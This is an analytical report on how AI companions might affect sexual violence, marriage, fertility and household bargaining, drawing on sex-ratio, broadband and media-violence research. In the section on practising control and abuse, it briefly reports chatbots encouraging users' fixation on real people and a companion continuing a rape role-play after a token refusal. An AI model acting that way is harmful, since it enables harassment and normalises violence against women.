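*The Internet Effects on Sex Crime and Murder* (Nolte, 2017) used technical peculiarities of the German network that determined which municipalities could get fast internet. It found that child sexual abuse fell where broadband arrived, while rape did not change. The same economist, under the new surname Diegmann, published the study in 2019 as *The internet effects on sex crime offenses*, which describes the result as a substitution effect. Todd Kendall's 2007 comparison of US states had found that rape fell as internet use rose.

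Of the findings in these two studies, the fall in child abuse in Germany best supports sedation, because it suggests that some people replaced an offence with something online. But it concerns a small group of offenders, and neither study found that broadband reduced rape. A forecast that companions will reduce violence against adult women would have to rely on Kendall's state comparison and on national trends.

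The type of pornography may matter as well as the amount. *Violent pornography use linked to sexual aggression risk among university students* (Petrova, 2026) reports that students who watch violent pornography are more likely to commit sexual aggression, especially if they believe the videos reflect reality and think their friends blame victims. *Watching violent online pornography is linked to poorer sexual health*, also by Petrova, describes research in which young adults who watched violent material had less empathy and accepted violence against women more than those who watched nonviolent material. Aggressive people may prefer violent videos, so neither link shows that the videos cause aggression.

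Studies of recent laws that restrict access to pornography are unlikely to show whether it reduces sexual violence. *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* (Brown, Davis and Pope, 2026) found that age-verification laws in 25 US states cut time on adult sites by only about 10 per cent. Many people hid their location or used sites that ignored the law. If removing all pornography would raise sexual violence by 20 per cent, and the effect were proportional, these laws would raise it by 2 per cent, which researchers could easily miss among ordinary changes in crime.

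### Violent films and games

Research on films gives clearer evidence that entertainment can reduce violence for a few hours. In 2009 the economists Gordon Dahl and Stefano DellaVigna compared assaults in the United States on days when violent films drew large and small audiences, using releases from 1995 to 2004. For every extra million people in the audience, violent crime fell by 1.1 to 1.3 per cent between 6 p.m. and midnight, and by more over the next six hours.

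Violent films attract people who are more likely to fight, and while those people are in a cinema they are not drinking or fighting. "Does Movie Violence Increase Violent Crime?" also found no sign of extra violence in the following three weeks. However, its method could not detect changes over years, which matter more for a forecast.

Longer-term studies of violent games suggest the opposite. In 2018 Anna Prescott, James Sargent and Jay Hull combined 24 studies of more than 17,000 young people. Those who played violent games more often became more physically aggressive later, even after the researchers accounted for earlier aggression. The standardised effect was small, at about 0.11, or about 0.08 with further adjustments. The studies measured acts such as hitting someone or fighting at school, which are much more common than serious crime.

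The two results are compatible. A game or film can keep a young man away from a fight tonight while its content makes him slightly more aggressive over the following year. A forecaster of companions' effects therefore needs to separate the effect of the time a man spends with one from the effect of what he does in that time.

### Practising control and abuse

Maria Kuznetsova, a human rights expert and fellow at Harvard's Carr Center, argues that an AI companion that can never say no lets users practise violating boundaries, and that violence accepted in a virtual space may come to seem normal towards real people. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) similarly argues that people usually resist verbal abuse or leave, but a companion may put up with it indefinitely, so that the user never faces the usual consequences.

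*Invisible No More* (McGlynn, McDermott and colleagues, 2026) applies the argument to simulated sexual violence. It describes a test by the writer Laura Bates, who introduced a rape scenario on the companion app EVA AI. The character refused and shuddered, but continued the conversation. McGlynn and colleagues think such role-play may be more harmful than pornography because the user and the chatbot create the story together, and the chatbot adapts to him.

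The rehearsal argument depends on whether behaviour towards a chatbot carries over to people. Practice might build a habit, or weaken a man's sense that refusal matters. He might instead keep the two apart, as most players of violent games presumably do. A man who acts out a fantasy with software might even be less inclined to act it out with a person, as the sedation hypothesis predicts. In support of the rehearsal argument, Kuznetsova states that internet pornography has increased sexual violence, but the Norwegian and German results conflict on whether it has.

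McGlynn and colleagues searched more than 2,300 studies and found only 12 that dealt with chatbots and violence against women and girls. Half concerned one companion app, Replika, nine relied on data from 2023 or earlier, and only five were peer-reviewed.

Their report also describes another way real women have been harmed. In one US case, a man convicted of stalking had used chatbots to impersonate his victim and invite strangers to her home. Journalists at Futurism identified at least ten cases in which chatbots, mainly ChatGPT, had encouraged a user's fixation on another person. These men used chatbots to pursue someone rather than replace her, so sedation would not apply to them. The cases show that such harm happens, but not how often, or whether the men would have behaved differently without a chatbot.

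### Sexism among users

The closest evidence about young men who treat AI as a companion comes from *Digital companions* (Arvidsson, 2026), a student study at Durham University that surveyed 401 British men aged 18 to 25. It measured "relational" use with statements such as "I think of my AI as something like a companion or friend", so it covered friendship as well as romance. Men who scored higher on relational use also scored higher on hostile sexism, meaning openly negative or adversarial attitudes to women. The correlation was 0.44, large for a survey of this kind.

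Relational use also correlated with a stronger sense of entitlement (0.35) and with benevolent sexism (0.27), a protective but condescending view of women. Together, the three attitudes accounted for a quarter of the variation in relational use. Arvidsson questioned each man once and treats the links as associations only. The same correlation would appear whether men who resent women prefer a software partner or talking to one makes men more resentful.

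Experiments can separate these explanations, but the available ones study other people and other uses of chatbots. *Anthropomorphic AI Chatbots Increase Belief In a Sexist Stereotype Among Conservative Women* (Williams-Ceci, Minkowitz and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 2,065 participants. Humanlike chatbots strengthened conservative women's belief in a sexist stereotype, partly because the women saw the chatbots as trustworthy. This shows that a chatbot can shift such beliefs, but not that a companion makes men more sexist.

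None of these studies measured how users treat real people, so nobody knows whether companion use makes men more or less violent. *Is sexism associated with the use of relational aggression by young adults?* found that people with more hostile sexism were more likely to harm others through their relationships, and that this link was stronger among men when the aggression was reactive. But a forecaster cannot combine this result with Arvidsson's to infer how companion use relates to aggression. If companion use and aggression each had a correlation of 0.44 with hostile sexism, the correlation between them could still be anything from −0.61 to 1.

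### Which findings carry over to companions

The film result should carry over best to AI companions, because it depends mainly on where men spend their time. A man talking to a companion at home on a Saturday night can't get into a fight outside a bar. The reduction in violence would be small if he would have stayed home anyway, and young single American men without a degree were already spending more time alone with screens before today's companions existed.

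The broadband results apply less well to companions, because broadband brought pornography, dating sites and easier reporting of crime all at once. If the internet increased rape in Norway partly by helping offenders meet victims, companions might have the opposite effect by leading some men to stop dating and so meet fewer women. The findings on violent pornography are relevant to violent role-play, but they have little bearing on users who mostly want affection. Developers can also change whether companions comply with violent requests.

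Low violence among incels is a poor guide to how companion users will behave, because incels have forums that reinforce their grievances, while companion users need not share an identity or blame anyone for being single. Brooks and colleagues found that incel language was more common where there were few single women, which may be more useful for forecasting what happens if women withdraw from dating. Even then, the finding would support a forecast of more online hostility, not more violence.

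In case A, withdrawal leaves 16 per cent more men without a partner, which could increase crime. The table shows how much sedation would offset the extra crime. It assumes companions change only the behaviour of the 100 men who withdraw, and leaves out any change in competition between men.

| Offending by the 100 men, compared with other unpartnered men | Change in crime by men if unpartnered men offend at twice the rate of partnered men | Change in crime by men if unpartnered men commit all of it |
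|---|---|---|
| Half lower | −3% | +1% |
| A quarter lower | 0% | +9% |
| The same | +4% | +16% |
| A quarter higher | +8% | +24% |

To keep crime at its starting level, companions would have to reduce these men's offending by about a quarter under the milder assumption and by more than half under the stronger one. No study of an earlier substitute shows a lasting reduction that large in men's violence. A forecaster should therefore start by assuming that a companion does not change a man's own violence, then show how the forecast would differ if that violence rose or fell by a quarter.

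## Marriage, births and lasting couples

The matching rule predicts how many couples form, and past shortages of men or women are the best available test of it. Wars and imprisonment have removed men from partner markets, and parents' preference for sons has left some markets short of women. Economists have estimated how weddings, births and divorces changed in several of these cases.

### France after the First World War

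France drafted 8 million of its 10 million men aged 15 to 50 in World War I, and about 1.3 million of them died in combat (Boehnke and Gay, 2017). The adult sex ratio fell from 98 men per 100 women to 88. The shortage was much worse among people who could marry. There were about two men for every three women among single, widowed and divorced people aged 30 or under, according to *Sex Ratios and the Marriage Market* (2021), an Economist Writing Every Day blog post on the main study of these losses. War kills mainly young men, so it shrinks the partner market by a much larger share than the population. Withdrawal into AI companions would do the same if most of the people who withdraw are young and single.

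The main study, *Marrying Up* (Abramitzky, Delavande and Vasconcelos, 2011), compares how marriage changed from before to after the war in regions that lost many men and regions that lost fewer. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes lasting differences between regions and changes that affected the whole country. Where more men had died, men became more likely to marry and women less likely, births outside marriage rose, and divorce fell.

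The marriage results go in the direction the matching rule predicts. Under that rule, if 100 of 1,000 men die, the share of surviving men in couples rises from 67 to 70 per cent and the share of women in couples falls to 63 per cent.

The shortage also changed who married whom. In a working-paper version, Abramitzky, Delavande and Vasconcelos (2010) estimated that a fall from 100 to 90 men per 100 women made men 8 percentage points more likely to marry a woman of a higher social class. The ratio falls to 96 in case A, so a proportional effect would be about 3 points. The direction should carry over, though class boundaries in 1920s France are a poor guide to today's.

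Most Frenchwomen eventually married. Bree notes in *The Impact of WWI on marriage, divorce and gender relations* that the war killed nearly a quarter of the men born between 1891 and 1895, yet the share of women who never married rose only a little. Some women probably married men outside the usual age range, which would fit the smaller age gap between spouses that Abramitzky and colleagues found in the hardest-hit regions.

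### The Soviet Union after the Second World War

The Soviet Union lost 26 to 27 million people in the Second World War, about 20 million of them male. Among people in their twenties, the ratio fell from 91 men per 100 women in 1941 to 65 in 1946. *The Lasting Effect of Sex Ratio Imbalance on Marriage and Family* (Brainerd, 2016) uses unpublished records from Soviet archives to examine how this shortage of men had affected Russian families by 1959. It compares people born in different years within the same region, because the war killed far more men born in some years than in others.

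A fall in the sex ratio as large as the one the war caused lowered the share of women who were married by 5 to 7 percentage points, from an average of 62 per cent. More women had children outside marriage, though the size of the increase is uncertain. One set of adjustments gives 68 extra births a year per 1,000 unmarried women, and another gives about 13.

The results for men conflict with the French results. With the adjustments Brainerd prefers, men were about 6 percentage points less likely to be married where men were scarcer. With other adjustments, the shortage had no clear effect on men.

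Brainerd attributes this pattern to the Family Code of 1944, which made divorce slow and expensive and freed men from any duty to support children they fathered outside marriage. Both changes made marriage less attractive to men relative to staying single. As a check, Brainerd ran the same analysis on the census of 1926, when either spouse could end a marriage by filing at a local office and fathers had to support all their children, and found no detectable link between the sex ratio and marriage. The shortage of men was milder in 1926 and the census was less accurate, so the comparison supports the explanation without proving it.

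If Brainerd is right, scarce men marry more when marriage is attractive to them and less when single life is cheap or pleasant. AI companions make single life more pleasant, so their effect may be closer to the Soviet result than to the French one.

Divorce also moved in opposite directions, falling in the hardest-hit French regions and rising in Soviet cities. A shortage of men gives a wife less reason to leave and a husband more, so divorce could fall or rise. An AI companion could make leaving easier for both spouses, though the survey in *Secret Soulmates* could not test this.

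### Why the Japanese shortage faded

By 1947, Japan had only about 76 men for every 100 women at age 26. Ogasawara and Igarashi (2021), in *The Impacts of the Gender Imbalance on the Marriage Market*, used differences in military deaths to isolate the effect of this shortage on marriage. Women were less likely to marry where men were scarcer, but men could marry even where losses were extreme. The effect on women weakened between 1950 and 1955 as younger people, whose numbers the war had not reduced, reached marrying age.

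A shortage of partners caused by AI companions might not fade in this way. The generations that reached marrying age after a war had balanced numbers of men and women, but romantic use of AI is most common among the young, so each new generation could withdraw from dating as much as the last or more.

The Japanese study also offers a rare test of what happens when single life improves. In 1953 the government restored pensions for war widows, who lost them if they remarried. Widows were already less likely to remarry where men were scarce, and this pattern became clearer after 1953. Ogasawara and Igarashi suggest the pension was part of the reason. This resembles case B with the sexes reversed, because the number of people looking stays the same but one side has more to lose by pairing up. The comparison is loose because someone with an AI companion can keep it after pairing up, unless the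 new partner objects.

### Men in prison

Prison resembles withdrawal more closely than war does, because prisoners are alive and later return to the partner market. *Male Incarceration, the Marriage Market, and Female Outcomes* (Charles and Luoh, 2010) compares marriage markets in the United States where imprisonment grew at different speeds. Charles and Luoh treated each combination of race, place and age as a separate market, because Americans tend to marry people of their own race and a similar age who live nearby. Higher male imprisonment appears to have made women less likely to marry, and it modestly reduced the quality of the husbands they found.

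Later evidence is more mixed. *Baby's Gone* (O'Keefe, 2019) examined a 1994 North Carolina law that lengthened prison sentences. Average time served rose from 8.7 months for prisoners who entered in 1994 to 17.5 months for those who entered in 1996, while the number and type of people entering prison showed no break in trend. Within a year, the number of men in prison per prime-age woman had risen by 60 per cent for Black women and 40 per cent for white women. White women became less likely to be married, but Black women did not, even though they had lost more men.

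One explanation comes from the sociologist William Julius Wilson, who argued in 1987 that women consider some men unmarriageable because they have no job or have been to prison. Removing men whom few women would have married has little effect on marriage. AI companions should also have little effect if they mainly draw away such men, as in the earlier example, where the number of couples fell least when less sought-after men withdrew.

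*Is Marriage for White People?* (Caucutt, Guner and Rauh, 2018) compares how the number of men and their prospects affect the racial gap in marriage in the United States. In 2006, 67 per cent of white women aged 25 to 54 were married, compared with 34 per cent of Black women. In the paper's model, giving Black women as many potential partners as white women closed about 20 per cent of the gap, while giving Black men the same risks of prison and unemployment as white men closed about half. Forecasters should therefore be wary of predicting a collapse in marriage from the number of men alone. AI companions would reduce marriage more if they also led men to work or study less, but none of these studies can show whether they would.

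### Where women are scarce

When women are scarce, some men will stay single even if every woman marries. Projections cited by Schacht and Kramer put the surplus of young men in large parts of China at 15 to 20 per cent over several decades. Even if every woman married, 13 per cent of men would stay single with 115 men for every 100 women, and 17 per cent with 120.

In such a market, women's withdrawal reduces the number of couples much more than men's. If 10 of the 115 men stop looking, the remaining 105 can still form 100 couples with the 100 women. If 10 of the 100 women stop looking, 10 couples are lost because no other women can replace them. Near balance, as in case A, only about one couple is lost for every three people who withdraw. AI boyfriends could therefore reduce marriage in a rural Chinese county much more than AI girlfriends could, although most of the reported users in China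 live in cities.

A surplus of men does not always leave more of them single. *Sex ratios and union formation in the historical population* covers French settlers in the St. Lawrence Valley, now in Quebec, from 1670 to 1750. When men heavily outnumbered women, women typically married before they were 18, and as the numbers evened out, their typical age at marriage rose to about 22. Men's typical age stayed between 25 and 27.5, and the share of men still unmarried at 45 did not depend on the sex ratio. This may be partly because men in a growing population can wait for the next, larger generation of women. Men in China cannot do this, because each recent generation there has been smaller than the one before.

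Social rules can also keep men from marrying. Schacht and Kramer point to India, where caste limits whom people may marry and women often marry into families of higher status. Men of the lowest status may have no prospects even where the numbers of men and women are nearly equal, and a change in the sex ratio would do little to help them.

### Whether plentiful men become more committed

Schacht and Kramer interpret their comparison of US counties as support for the scarce-men theory, which holds that men are more willing to commit where women are scarce. Where there were 10 more men per 100 women aged 15 to 45, the share of women who were married was 3.1 percentage points higher, and the share of men who were married was 0.9 points higher. The share of births outside marriage was 3.8 points lower, and the share of households headed by a woman was 1.8 points lower.

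The matching rule can test whether the ratio of men to women alone could explain this. On average, 56 per cent of men and 53 per cent of women in these counties were married. If husbands and wives live in the same county, that implies about 94 adult men of all ages for every 100 women. The higher marriage rates in counties with more young men imply about 98 men per 100 women. If G is unchanged, the rule predicts that this increase would raise the married share of women from 53 to 54 per cent and lower that of men from 56 to 55 per cent. Schacht and Kramer's estimates are 56 per cent for women and 57 per cent for men. Reproducing them requires G to be about 8 per cent higher, meaning that marriage is worth more, or single life less, where men are plentiful.

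Greater commitment by men would explain the higher G, but so would other differences between counties. A county with a large university has many young women and few married people. A county with steady jobs for men may attract men and also make them better husbands. The study adjusted for income and schooling but not for the presence of a large university or steady jobs for men, and it was not a natural experiment.

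Many people worry that men will turn from courtship to aggression if the surplus becomes large enough. Schacht and Kramer accept that such a threshold might exist but doubt that China will reach it, for three reasons:

- China's sex ratios appeared to have peaked and begun to fall.
- Men's interest in long-term relationships rose with the surplus even in populations approaching 150 men per 100 women.
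- In an animal species with nearly three males per female, males fought no more than usual. They became more willing to let a female eat them in exchange for a single mating.

The second reason is the strongest, although a man who wants a relationship can still be violent. The first is about how large the surplus will get, not what a large surplus does, and the third gives little evidence about people. The county data can't answer the question either, because Schacht and Kramer left out counties with fewer than 80 or more than 120 men per 100 women. This hardly matters for a forecast about the United States, since none of the three cases comes close to such a ratio.

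### What this adds to cases A, B and C

In case A, the matching rule gives 613 couples, 54 fewer than at the start. This assumes the men who are still looking want marriage as much as before. If scarcity reduces their commitment as much as the US county evidence suggests, G would fall from 2 to about 1.85 and the number of couples to about 596, a loss of 71 instead of 54. The French evidence supports the smaller loss, because scarce men there married more. A forecaster could reasonably give both figures.

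In cases B and C the ratio of men to women looking for a partner does not change, so the studies of war and prison are of little use here. The Japanese pension is the closest parallel, and it supports the direction of the prediction but gives no usable estimate of its size. Zhao's survey of people with virtual partners is no more useful, because its results were mixed.

If women withdrew from the partner market instead of men, men would be plentiful and, under the commitment argument, more willing to commit. That would partly offset the loss of couples, except where nearly every woman already marries.

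### From couples lost to births lost

The number of births often falls less than the number of couples, because people postpone children and some have them without a partner. Brainerd's figures for 1959 imply that the wartime shortage of men reduced births by an average of 1.4 per woman, but that calculation counts postponed births as lost. In censuses taken in Belarus and Ukraine around 2000, older women who had faced a shortage as large as the war's reported only 0.15 to 0.20 fewer children over their lifetimes, from an average of about two. The shortage raised the share who never married by 3.4 percentage points and the share who never had children by 3.1 points.

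Other cases show the same recovery. *Unbalanced sex ratios in Germany caused by World War II* found that women who faced a shortage of men had fewer children when young but more than made up for it later. In North Carolina, O'Keefe found fewer births to young Black women but no difference in the number of children women had by later ages.

Births can also fall more than the number of couples does. Soviet wives had fewer children where men were scarcer, possibly because their husbands wanted fewer and had more say in the decision. Hudson and Moscoso Boedo found that smaller families among married people account for part of the recent decline in American births. AI companions could add to that decline if they take up couples' time or make relationships less secure.

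The table gives the number of children in each case under three sets of assumptions. In the first, each couple has 1.8 children over a lifetime and each woman without a partner has 0.4, so the starting market of 667 couples produces 1,334 children. In the second, half of the lost couples also form later and have as many children as they would have had. In the third, the lost couples don't form later, and one couple in ten has one child fewer.

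| | Couples lost | Children lost, basic assumptions | Children lost if half the couples form later | Children lost if remaining couples also have fewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 54 (8.1%) | 76 (5.7%) | 38 (2.8%) | 137 (10.3%) |
| Case B | 23 (3.4%) | 32 (2.4%) | 16 (1.2%) | 97 (7.2%) |
| Case C | 46 (6.9%) | 64 (4.8%) | 32 (2.4%) | 127 (9.5%) |

The 1.8 and 0.4 are round numbers chosen for illustration. In case A, each of the 54 lost couples means 1.4 fewer children (1.8 minus 0.4), or about 76 fewer in total. In case B, smaller families among the couples who do form account for twice as many lost births as the lost couples do. A forecaster who studies only whether companions keep people single could miss most of the effect.

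### Where marriage is already late and rare

The recovery in Germany depended on women having time to catch up. A woman who meets her husband at 27 instead of 24 can still have two or three children, but one who meets him at 39 instead of 36 may have none. Three years with a companion therefore reduce births more where people already marry late.

When companions improve single life, the number of couples also falls by a larger percentage where couples are rarer. In case B, two-thirds of people are in couples at the start. If only a third are, which corresponds to a G of 0.5, the same improvement in men's single lives reduces the number of couples by 22. That is almost as many as in case B, but out of 333 couples instead of 667, so the fall is 6.5 per cent instead of 3.4. Where few people marry, a larger share of those who do are close to choosing single life, so a small change leads a larger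 share of them to choose it.

This does not apply to the withdrawals in case A, where the percentage fall in couples is about the same whether marriage is common or rare. But when fewer people are looking for a partner, fewer have to withdraw to produce that fall. If half of single people have already stopped looking for other reasons, 20 withdrawals are twice as large a share of those still looking.

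### Falling rates before companions

Marriage and births were declining long before chatbots were widely used. Caucutt and colleagues report that between 1970 and 2013 the share of American women aged 25 to 54 who had ever married fell from 94 to 79 per cent among white women and from 89 to 50 per cent among Black women. According to official US statistics, the marriage rate fell from 8.2 per 1,000 people in 2000 to 6.1 in 2023. Births fell from about 2.1 per woman in 2007 to about 1.6 in 2024.

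China's decline has been faster. Couples registered about 13.5 million marriages in 2013 and 6.1 million in 2024, according to the Ministry of Civil Affairs. Births fell from 9.5 million in 2024 to 7.9 million in 2025.

Companions will probably make no visible difference to national totals. If 1 per cent of men and 0.6 per cent of women withdraw, a tenth of the numbers in case A, couples fall by about 0.8 per cent and births, on the basic assumptions, by about 0.6 per cent. In the United States, which has about 3.6 million births a year, that would eventually mean about 20,000 fewer a year. Chinese marriages fell by a fifth in 2024 alone, then rose by about a tenth in 2025, the year in which downloads of leading Chinese companion apps peaked. Nobody could detect an effect of less than 1 per cent amid changes that large.

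AI companions could reduce marriages and births by an amount too small to see in national totals, adding to a decline that has other causes. That earlier decline also makes it easy to overestimate the effect of companions. People who have given up on marriage for reasons such as housing costs or work may turn to a companion afterwards, so companion use and singlehood would rise together even if companions kept nobody single. Because marriage would probably fall anyway, a useful forecast states how much lower marriages and births would be than without companions, and for which ages and places.

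## Bargaining power between men and women

AI companions could change relationships even if the number of couples hardly falls. A companion gives some people a better alternative to their relationship, and so more bargaining power within it, whether or not they leave.

In the example that illustrated Becker's theory, a man and a woman can each produce 10 units alone and 26 together. If they split the gain of 6 evenly, each has 13. If an AI companion raises what the man would have alone from 10 to 12, the gain from being together falls to 4. An even split then leaves him with 14 and her with 12, although she has never used a companion.

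| | Man alone | Woman alone | Together | Man's share | Woman's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No companions | 10 | 10 | 26 | 13 | 13 |
| Single life improves for the man | 12 | 10 | 26 | 14 | 12 |
| Single life improves for the woman | 10 | 12 | 26 | 12 | 14 |
| Single life improves for both | 12 | 12 | 26 | 13 | 13 |
| The man benefits as much in the couple as alone | 12 | 10 | 28 | 15 | 13 |

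In the last row, the man keeps his companion after pairing up and enjoys it just as much, so the woman loses nothing. The even split is a simplification, because how a real couple divides the gain also depends on how many other men and women are available, an effect economists have measured.

### How spouses divide their income

Economists long treated a household as if it were one person with one set of wishes. On that view, a shortage of women in a state should not affect which spouse works longer hours. Chiappori, Fortin and Lacroix (2001), in *Marriage Market, Divorce Legislation and Household Labor Supply*, used a "collective" model instead, which treats husband and wife as two people:

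1. Each spouse has their own wishes about spending and free time, and may also care about the other's happiness.
2. The couple wastes nothing. If some arrangement would make one spouse happier and leave the other no worse off, they find it.
3. Their decisions then look as if they had divided their income from sources other than work, after which each chose separately how much to work and spend. The "sharing rule" describes the division.
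4. Some circumstances change the division without changing what either spouse wants or what the household can afford. The sex ratio and divorce laws are examples.

If women are scarce, a wife should receive a larger share of the household's income. People with more income tend to take more free time, so she should do fewer hours of paid work and her husband should do more. Researchers can therefore use hours of work, which surveys often record, to estimate the transfer between spouses, which is rarely recorded.

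Chiappori and his co-authors applied the model to 1,618 American couples in which both spouses worked in 1988. For each couple, they calculated the percentage of men among people of the husband's age and race in the same state. When that percentage was one point higher, wives worked about 23 fewer hours a year and husbands about 40 more.

To turn hours into money, they compared these differences with the effect of extra income. Wives' hours fell by as much as if the household had received about $3,100 more. Wives got about 70 cents of each extra dollar, so they gained about $2,160. Husbands' hours rose by as much as if the household had lost about $7,200, and the husbands' 30 per cent share of that loss was also about $2,160. The 70–30 split follows from the requirement that one spouse's gain equal the other's loss.

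The published estimate is $2,163 a year in 1988 dollars, more than a quarter of the average couple's income from sources other than work. A one-point rise in men's share is a bigger change than it sounds, since going from 50 to 51 per cent means going from 100 to 104 men per 100 women. The estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error from about $430 to $3,900.

The study compared states, so differences in their industries could explain part of the result. A state with many jobs for men attracts male workers and may offer wives less work. But single women should then also work less where men are plentiful, and Chiappori and colleagues found that they worked more. Single men's hours showed no clear link. It is harder to rule out that more men with poor job prospects find wives where men are scarce, which would lower husbands' average hours without any bargaining.

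### The children of immigrants

The economist Joshua Angrist avoided some of these problems in *How Do Sex Ratios Affect Marriage and Labor Markets?* (2002) by comparing ethnic groups instead of places. He studied the American-born children of immigrants in the censuses of 1910, 1920 and 1940. Many of them married within their own ethnic group, including more than 85 per cent of the married women of Italian and of Jewish descent. The number of men and women arriving from Italy therefore affected the marriage prospects of Italian Americans born in the United States.

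Immigration law then changed those numbers. Most early immigrants were men, but the quotas that Congress introduced in the 1920s favoured relatives of people already in the country. Among young Italian immigrants, the ratio fell from 221 men per 100 women in 1910 to 104 in 1940. Angrist compared changes in marriage and work across 11 groups whose ratios had changed by different amounts.

A rise from 100 to 125 men per 100 women made women about 3 percentage points more likely to have married and about 2.5 points less likely to have a paid job. Men also became slightly more likely to marry. Their wages, which Angrist estimated from their occupations, rose by just under 1 per cent, a result of borderline statistical significance. Angrist interprets these results to mean that scarce women could insist on commitment, and that men facing more competition worked harder to become good providers.

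The fall in women's paid work is weaker evidence of their bargaining power than it looks. Women in this period usually left their jobs when they married, and many employers dismissed those who did not. Much of the fall therefore probably came from more women marrying, rather than from wives negotiating more free time. A wife who had given up her wage also had less to live on if the marriage went badly.

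Angrist also shows how migration can distort comparisons between places. When he compared states, men were less likely to marry where there were more men per woman, the opposite of what he found across ethnic groups. He suggests that young single men moved west to find work, which raised both the number of men and the number of bachelors in some states.

### Colonial Australia

Grosjean and Khattar, in *It's Raining Men! Hallelujah?* (2019), used the transportation of convicts to Australia to study how a surplus of men affected women's lives, both at the time and more than a century later. In the first colonial censuses, the average county had about three men for every woman. In counties with more men per woman, women were more likely to marry and less likely to have a paid job or a high-ranking occupation.

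Scarcity let these women choose among many men but did not give them much freedom, because they had few ways to support themselves without a man. According to the governor of New South Wales, a female convict could become a domestic servant, marry, or live in a "female factory", which was part textile mill and part prison.

The imbalance disappeared long ago, but Grosjean and Khattar found its traces in a modern household survey and the 2011 census. They compared areas that began with a natural ratio of men to women with areas that began with about three men per woman. In the second kind of area:

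- Women work about 6 per cent fewer paid hours.
- They have 2.3 more hours of leisure a week, more than half the average gap in leisure between women and men.
- They are less likely to have high-ranking jobs.
- Both sexes agree more often that men should earn the money while women look after the home and children.

The bargaining theory predicts that women can ask for more when they are scarce. More leisure fits this prediction, but lower-ranking jobs and conservative attitudes fit it less well. In *On the Long-Run Consequences of Male Biased Sex Ratios*, Grosjean concludes that the outcome may be better for some women but not necessarily for all. *Male-biased Sex Ratios and Masculinity Norms* reports that men in these areas are also more concentrated in stereotypically male jobs.

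Places with many men might have differed from the start, for example because their mines or farms offered women little work. To account for this, Grosjean and Khattar adjusted for minerals, land and the early economy and, like the Australian study of violence, relied on the sex ratio among convicts. The link with attitudes appears only among people whose parents were born in Australia, and only where people tend to marry partners like themselves. Parents seem to pass on their views, and anyone who rejects those views may find it harder to marry, which would help explain why the link has lasted.

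The Australian evidence is more useful for forecasting the direction of companions' effects than their size, because none of the three cases comes close to three men per woman and Australia's surplus of men lasted more than a century. As with violence, norms could also delay the effects, so even if companions strengthened women's position, wives might not see an equal improvement at home or at work within twenty years.

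### How the more numerous sex competes

If the scarcer sex can ask for more, people of the more numerous sex should have to offer more. The clearest evidence comes from Chinese families with sons. Chinese households saved 16 per cent of disposable income in 1990 and 30 per cent in 2007. Wei and Zhang (2011), in *The Competitive Saving Motive*, attribute about half of this increase to parents trying to make their sons more attractive as husbands.

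One study compared otherwise similar rural families in Chinese counties with different ratios of young men to young women. Where there were 114 men per 100 women instead of 105, the savings rate of families with a son was about 12 percentage points higher. The savings rate of families with a daughter did not differ significantly. Brides' families expect a lot from the groom's family, which gives families with sons good reason to save. In 26 villages in Guizhou province, the median wedding in 2006 cost the groom's family more than eight times the average annual income per person.

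Families with daughters could expect richer sons-in-law, yet they did not save less. Wei and Zhang suggest that two motives cancel out. Parents are tempted to rely on the groom's money, but a daughter who brings little wealth of her own may have less say in her marriage. This explanation is consistent with the savings pattern, but they did not measure how much say wives had. High house prices could also have kept these families saving, at least in cities.

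The competition also leaves men as a group worse off, because the number who cannot marry stays the same however much their families save. Women gain from having richer husbands. In a later paper, Wei and Zhang (2016) report that families with sons in areas with a larger surplus of men are more likely to start businesses and take risky jobs. NBER's *The Competitive Saving Motive in China* outlines the general theory, which predicts that whichever sex is in surplus will tend to save more.

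Women may compete for partners differently when they outnumber men. In *Bare Market*, Uecker and Regnerus (2010) used a nationally representative sample of American college women to compare campuses with different shares of women. On campuses where women made up more of the student body, women went on fewer traditional dates, were less likely to have had a boyfriend at college and were more likely to be sexually active. They also had a lower opinion of the men on campus and of relationships there.

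Uecker and Regnerus think this is partly because women on such campuses have less power within couples and partly because they have more trouble finding a partner. Their results fit the scarce-men theory, in which men who can easily find someone else commit less. But students choose their colleges, and campuses with many women may differ from others in ways that affect dating. More sexual activity is not a loss for a woman who wants it, so the lower opinion of relationships is better evidence that the terms were worse for women.

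A surplus can affect behaviour even if nobody knows the statistics. Wei and Zhang point out that parents only have to hear from relatives and colleagues that sons are struggling to find a girlfriend. AI companions should affect behaviour in the same way. If women in a town stopped dating, the men there would notice fewer replies, even if they didn't know why. They might then offer more, or try harder to earn more.

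### Which sex gains more from companions

An AI companion gives people more bargaining power if it makes their single lives better, so its effect on the balance between men and women depends on which sex benefits more. The table compares cases A and B with versions that swap men and women. The last row assumes that women's single lives improve three-quarters as much as men's, roughly the ratio of young American women to young men who have chatted with a simulated partner. All figures are in the matching model's units.

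| | Transfer to wives | Average change for women looking | Average change for men looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 100 men and 60 women withdraw | −0.065 | −0.04 | +0.04 |
| A reversed: 100 women and 60 men withdraw | +0.065 | +0.04 | −0.04 |
| B: single life improves by 0.2 for men | −0.10 | −0.07 | +0.13 |
| B reversed: single life improves by 0.2 for women | +0.10 | +0.13 | −0.07 |
| Single life improves by 0.2 for men and 0.15 for women | −0.025 | +0.04 | +0.09 |

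Bargaining power shifts toward the sex that benefits more from companions. The last row probably best describes young Americans, and its results are much less alarming than those of case B. The terms of marriage move slightly against women, but women are still better off on average than they would be without companions. As in case B, women who never use a companion would be worse off. In Chinese cities, where most reported users are young women, the reversed cases may fit better.

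In case A, men's share of the people looking for a partner falls from 50 to 48.9 per cent. Based on the American estimate, this would shift roughly $2,350 a year, in 1988 dollars, from wives to husbands. Wives would work about 25 more hours a year and husbands about 44 fewer. The true shift could well be smaller, because some men who had withdrawn would return if they heard that women had become easier to please.

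The sex ratio estimate does not apply to case B, where the ratio does not change. Divorce laws are a closer parallel, since they change how well a spouse would live after leaving without changing how many men and women there are. Chiappori and colleagues scored each state from 0 to 4 according to how many of its divorce laws favoured women, such as laws that treat a husband's professional degree as shared property. Each extra point was associated with an additional transfer of about $4,310 a year to wives. This supports the direction of the effect predicted in case B, but nobody knows how many points would match the effect of a companion.

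Companions differ from divorce laws because people can use them while staying married. Some economists think that unhappy spouses fall back on an uncooperative marriage, in which each does the minimum, rather than on divorce. Chiappori and colleagues argue that their results count against the simple version of this theory, which predicts that the sex ratio has no effect on how much each spouse works. But a companion would improve both fallbacks, since a husband could talk to it after a divorce or while barely speaking to his wife. It could therefore affect couples who would never consider divorce.

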